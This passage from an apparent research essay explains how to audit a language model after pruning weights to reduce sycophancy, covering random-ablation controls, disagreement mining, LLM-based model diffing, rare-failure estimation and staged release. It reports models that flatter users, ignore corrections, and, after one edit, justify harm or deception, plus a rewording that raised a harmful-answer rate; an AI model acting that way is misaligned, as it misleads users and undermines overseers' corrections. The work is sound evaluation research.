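| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| 90 keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 random | 70.6 | 48.6 | 77.0 | 54.5 |
| 1,408 random | 70.5 | 47.8 | 80.2 | 53.7 |
| 4,288 random | 69.8 | 40.4 | 66.6 | 49.7 |
| 8,576 random | 57.9 | 22.0 | 48.0 | 32.0 |
| 144,064 random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

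Causing the same collapse required removing more than a thousand times as many random neurons. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving answers that could be scored. In separate tests, Ji and colleagues removed random neurons from one type of matrix at a time and neurons with unusually large weights. Neither caused a collapse, although removing the large-weight neurons from a Qwen model cut its MATH500 score from 74.8% to 10.8%. To check whether setting the neurons to zero was itself the problem, they replaced the keystone neurons' activity with its average value, or swapped in other neurons from the same matrix. Both still caused a collapse.

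The same checks apply to the sycophancy example. If the pruned Llama accepts corrections again when the auditor uses average values instead of zeros, the zeros caused the loss, and it may be avoidable.

But random removals can also do harm. Switching off 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B left its MMLU score at about 82% but reduced its MATH500 score from 94.2% to 63.8%, a regression that an auditor who checked only MMLU would miss. Ji and colleagues don't explain the drop or report how much it varies across repeated random draws. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), zeroing about 100 million random weights in a small Gemma model made its answers a third longer. An auditor should therefore compare the edited model with the original as well as with the randomly pruned control. If random pruning hurts corrections just as much as targeted pruning, the damage isn't specific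 to sycophancy, but users still lose the corrections.

Comparing a targeted removal with one random removal is not enough. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* uses three random draws, and *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) uses five. If a targeted removal is no different from a random one, it has a $1/(k+1)$ chance of doing more damage than all $k$ random removals. That chance is 17% with five draws and 5% with 19. Fewer draws are enough if the random results cluster tightly and the targeted result is far outside them. Adding test examples doesn't make up for having too few draws. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares targeted and random ablation on the same 100 examples, which helps show that a difference would hold on other examples, but not that it would hold for other random removals.

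### Varying the strength

The auditor can also multiply the selected weights by a factor $r$ instead of deleting them, and repeat the tests at values such as $r = 0.75$, $0.5$, $0.25$ and $0$. If sycophancy falls by half at $r = 0.5$ while responses to corrections hold steady, a partial removal may be the better choice. If sycophancy falls and responses to corrections get worse together at every value, the two behaviors probably depend on the same weights, and no value of $r$ will reduce the first without harming the second.

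Factors above 1 are also worth testing because, if the weights support both behaviors, strengthening them should make the model both more sycophantic and more open to corrections. Ji and colleagues found steep losses when they scaled their keystone neurons up or down, while random neurons tolerated a much wider range. If a removal hurts performance on a slice only near $r = 0$, it may have pushed the model into an unfamiliar state rather than removed something required for that slice.

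### Testing the model without its backups

A model can pass all these tests because backup components compensate for the removed ones. The auditor can find likely backups with conditional co-ablation, switch them off, and repeat the tests on the at-risk slices. Switching off backups may also harm the original model, so the comparison needs four versions: the original, the original without the backups, the pruned model, and the pruned model without the backups. If performance drops much more in the last version than in the second and third combined, the pruning has used up some of the model's redundancy.

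Shapira and colleagues' own mathematics shows why scores for single weights can't reveal this. If they set a group of weights $A$ to zero, the change in loss is roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_{w\in A} S(w) \;+\; \frac12 \sum_{w,v\in A} w\,v\,H_{wv}$$

where $S(w)$ is the score of weight $w$ and $H_{wv}$ measures how the effect of changing $w$ depends on $v$. Their selection method uses only the first sum. Two weights with small scores can still have a large joint effect through the second, and they note that removing very few weights doesn't guarantee that it is small.

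If the developer plans to quantize the model, or expects users to, the auditor can run an easier and more practical version of this test by quantizing both the original and the pruned model and comparing them again. This won't identify the backups, but it will show whether quantization degrades the pruned model more than the original.

### Mining unlabeled text for disagreements

All the tests so far depend on someone guessing what might go wrong. In disagreement mining, the auditor runs both models on a large amount of unlabeled text, collects the places where they differ, and looks for patterns. This requires no correct answers, at least until the auditor judges whether a difference is harmful.

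The simplest way is to calculate the KL divergence at every position, sort the results instead of averaging them, and read the worst cases. In a text of ten million tokens, a severe loss at one position in 10,000 would barely change the average, but it would put about a thousand positions near the top of the list. This takes one pass through the text with each model. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) automates a similar search by grouping words in similar contexts and finding groups that one model predicts better than another. The groups can be very narrow, such as "were" in "if you were" or exclamation marks after emotional statements, and overall perplexity doesn't reveal these differences.

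Other methods compare whole answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tests two of them on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and finds the simpler one competitive with the other. In the simpler method, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and a program groups similar descriptions and summarizes each group. In the other, a third model reads both sets of answers, and a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks internal activity into separate features) shows which features appear more often in one model's answers.

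The number of prompts is the main limitation for rare behaviors. At the rate OpenAI estimated, 1,000 random messages have about a 40% chance of including at least one with signs of suicidal thoughts.

Someone auditing a targeted removal knows exactly which weights or neurons were removed, so they can run the original model over a large collection of text and pick out the passages where those components contributed most. If many of these passages are legal arguments or Amharic news, the auditor can add those categories as new test slices. This search would miss removed components that serve as backups, because they contribute little while the main components are working.

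### Using language models as auditors

Pope and colleagues' method comes closest to a complete automated audit. It groups prompts by topic and collects answers from both models. For each group, one language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference in plain English. Another language model then scores how well new answers, unlabeled by source, fit that description. A proposal passes if the scores separate the two models' answers better than chance, after a correction for testing many proposals.

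In the first test, one copy of a Gemini model was instructed to adopt each of 36 personas, so the differences were known. The method identified the persona in every run, even from prompts about other topics. With the fact-edited Llama model, confirmed differences averaged 41 out of 135 on prompts about personality and values, 37 out of 50 on prompts meant to elicit stereotypes, and 13 out of 15 on questions about common misconceptions. Besides the drift toward Albania, the edited model was more willing to justify harm or deception.

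The method also found side effects in a Llama model that other researchers had retrained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 proposals about personality and values passed, but about 10 of the 50 on the stereotype prompts did. The retrained model more often left blanks or made factual mistakes when completing sentences about people and things. An auditor with only the personality prompts would have reported no side effects. None of these experiments removed components, so how well the method works on an ablated or pruned model is unknown.

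Proposing and testing a difference cost about 9 cents, or $18 for all 200 proposals in one comparison, but the method isn't designed to find rare failures. If an edit changes 1% of the answers in a group, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including a changed answer. Even a perfect description of a change that affects a share $s$ of answers and leaves the rest indistinguishable has an AUC of only $0.5 + s/2$. The weakest differences that passed had an AUC of about 0.57, which corresponds to a change in roughly one answer in seven. Testing narrower groups helps because a failure that is rare overall may be common within one of them.

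Automated auditing agents are language models that choose their own prompts. An agent tries some prompts, studies the answers, and then concentrates on topics where the two models seem to differ. Pope and colleagues suggest improving on their fixed prompts with this kind of adaptive search and with longer conversations. An agent might find that the pruned Llama model ignores one correction, then try corrections from doctors, search tools and earlier messages.

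Jones and colleagues point out that a program searching for bad behavior can find cases too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss cases that do occur because it searches the wrong kind of prompt. An agent that shares one of the audited model's weaknesses, such as poor Amharic, would probably miss failures there too.

### Estimating how often rare failures happen

When the auditor knows what a failure looks like but it almost never happens, ordinary sampling is expensive. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing in 500 samples. Importance sampling reduces the cost by using a second model $q$ that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. If $p$ is the model under test and $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

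$$\hat{P} = \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose $q$ fails in 100 of 500 answers, and each of those failures is 2,000 times less likely under $p$. Each then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate under $p$ is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues make $q$ by steering the tested model's internal activity toward unsafe answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. The method also worked for estimating rates of sycophancy and hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, though they tested only 20 leading questions for each behavior. An auditor could use it to compare how often the original and the pruned Llama agree with a dangerous false claim. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of failures, and the estimate will tend to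 be too low if the steered model rarely produces the kind of failure that matters.

The chance of a harmful answer can also depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat refusals. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would answer harmfully from about one in a million to 19%. An auditor therefore learns little about similar prompts from a precise estimate for one prompt.

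*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the related problem of estimating how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One method searches for inputs that produce the token and applies the same kind of correction. Another works without finding such an input. It splits the model's final activity on each of $n$ inputs into two parts, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many of the $n^2$ combinations would produce the token. About 65,000 inputs give over four billion combinations. The second method assumes that the two parts are independent, and it was less accurate than searching for inputs in the paper's tests.

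For the rarest tokens, the search often finds nothing and returns an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid many of these zeros by approaching the target in stages. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before. Each of these chances is easy to estimate. They note that the best method depends on which errors do more harm. The method with the $n^2$ combinations tends to overestimate, which may be the safer error in an audit. Both studies used models with only one to four layers and outputs of a single token, so they are far from estimating how often a full-size model ignores a correction.

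Newer methods work with whole answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) concentrates on partly written answers that seem informative about the failure, and samples from the original model without steering it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that doesn't need the tested model's weights. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of responses that use extreme amounts of computing resources. The probabilities apply to an artificial distribution of prompts, so they don't show how often users would encounter the problem. But they could still help an auditor compare a model before and after an edit, since both versions would face the same distribution.

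Jones and colleagues forecast failures across many more prompts than an auditor can test. They measure the probability $p$ that each prompt produces a failure, and find that $-\log p$ for the worst prompt, the one with the highest $p$, shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a failure one time in $10^6$, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in $10^4$. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is about one in $10^{2.7}$, or 0.2%, and for the worst of 100,000 it is about 1.7%.

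For dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 86% of the forecasts of the worst result among 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts use only the ten highest probabilities in the sample, so they depend heavily on which prompts are in it. They also assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones.

### Comparing the models' internals

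An auditor can also look for unexpected changes by comparing two models' internal activity instead of their answers. A crosscoder is a network that learns a single list of features from the activity of both models on the same text. Features that only one model uses may indicate differences in behavior. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies this method to models with different designs. It describes the method as a way to uncover "unknown unknowns" and as a first step whose findings other tests must confirm.

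In principle, a crosscoder trained on the original and edited models could reveal a lost feature even if no test prompt produces a wrong answer. But training one takes far more work than comparing answers, and its list of features can omit rare ones because they contribute little to the average error. Crosscoders also seem better suited to comparing models that have learned different things. After a small removal, most features may survive in a weaker form, and a small change in a feature needn't affect what the model writes.

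### What remains uncovered

No audit can cover every rare behavior, so none can show that a removal meets Li and colleagues' definition of success, which requires no loss on any other behavior. An audit can still put bounds on the damage.

One of those limits also covers failures that nobody thought of. Suppose the auditor draws 30,000 random messages from real use, runs both models on them, and finds no case where the edited model's answer is seriously worse. By the rule of three, the share of messages with any such regression is probably below 1 in 10,000, whatever its cause. This works only if the grader can recognize the damage, and the limit is much looser for rare kinds of messages. About 15 of the 30,000 would show signs of suicidal thoughts, and even if all 15 answers were good, the failure rate on such messages could still be 18%. The auditor therefore also needs separate, larger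 samples of rare but important requests.

A staged release extends the same test to new requests. The developer gives the edited model to a small share of users and checks the results before expanding access. The original model can also answer a sample of requests without users seeing its answers, so the developer can keep comparing the two models as people find new uses. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest failure probability observed so far and using it to forecast how much longer a model can run at low risk. User complaints are a poor substitute for these checks, because users may not realize that an earlier version would have accepted a correction that the edited model ignores.

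All of this depends on keeping the original model, which takes little extra storage. For a removal of 1,000 weights, the developer can save their old values and positions in a few kilobytes. When someone reports a strange answer, the developer can restore the weights and see whether the problem goes away. If the auditor can't set a tight enough limit on possible losses for a sensitive use, such as a crisis line, the developer can keep using the original model there.
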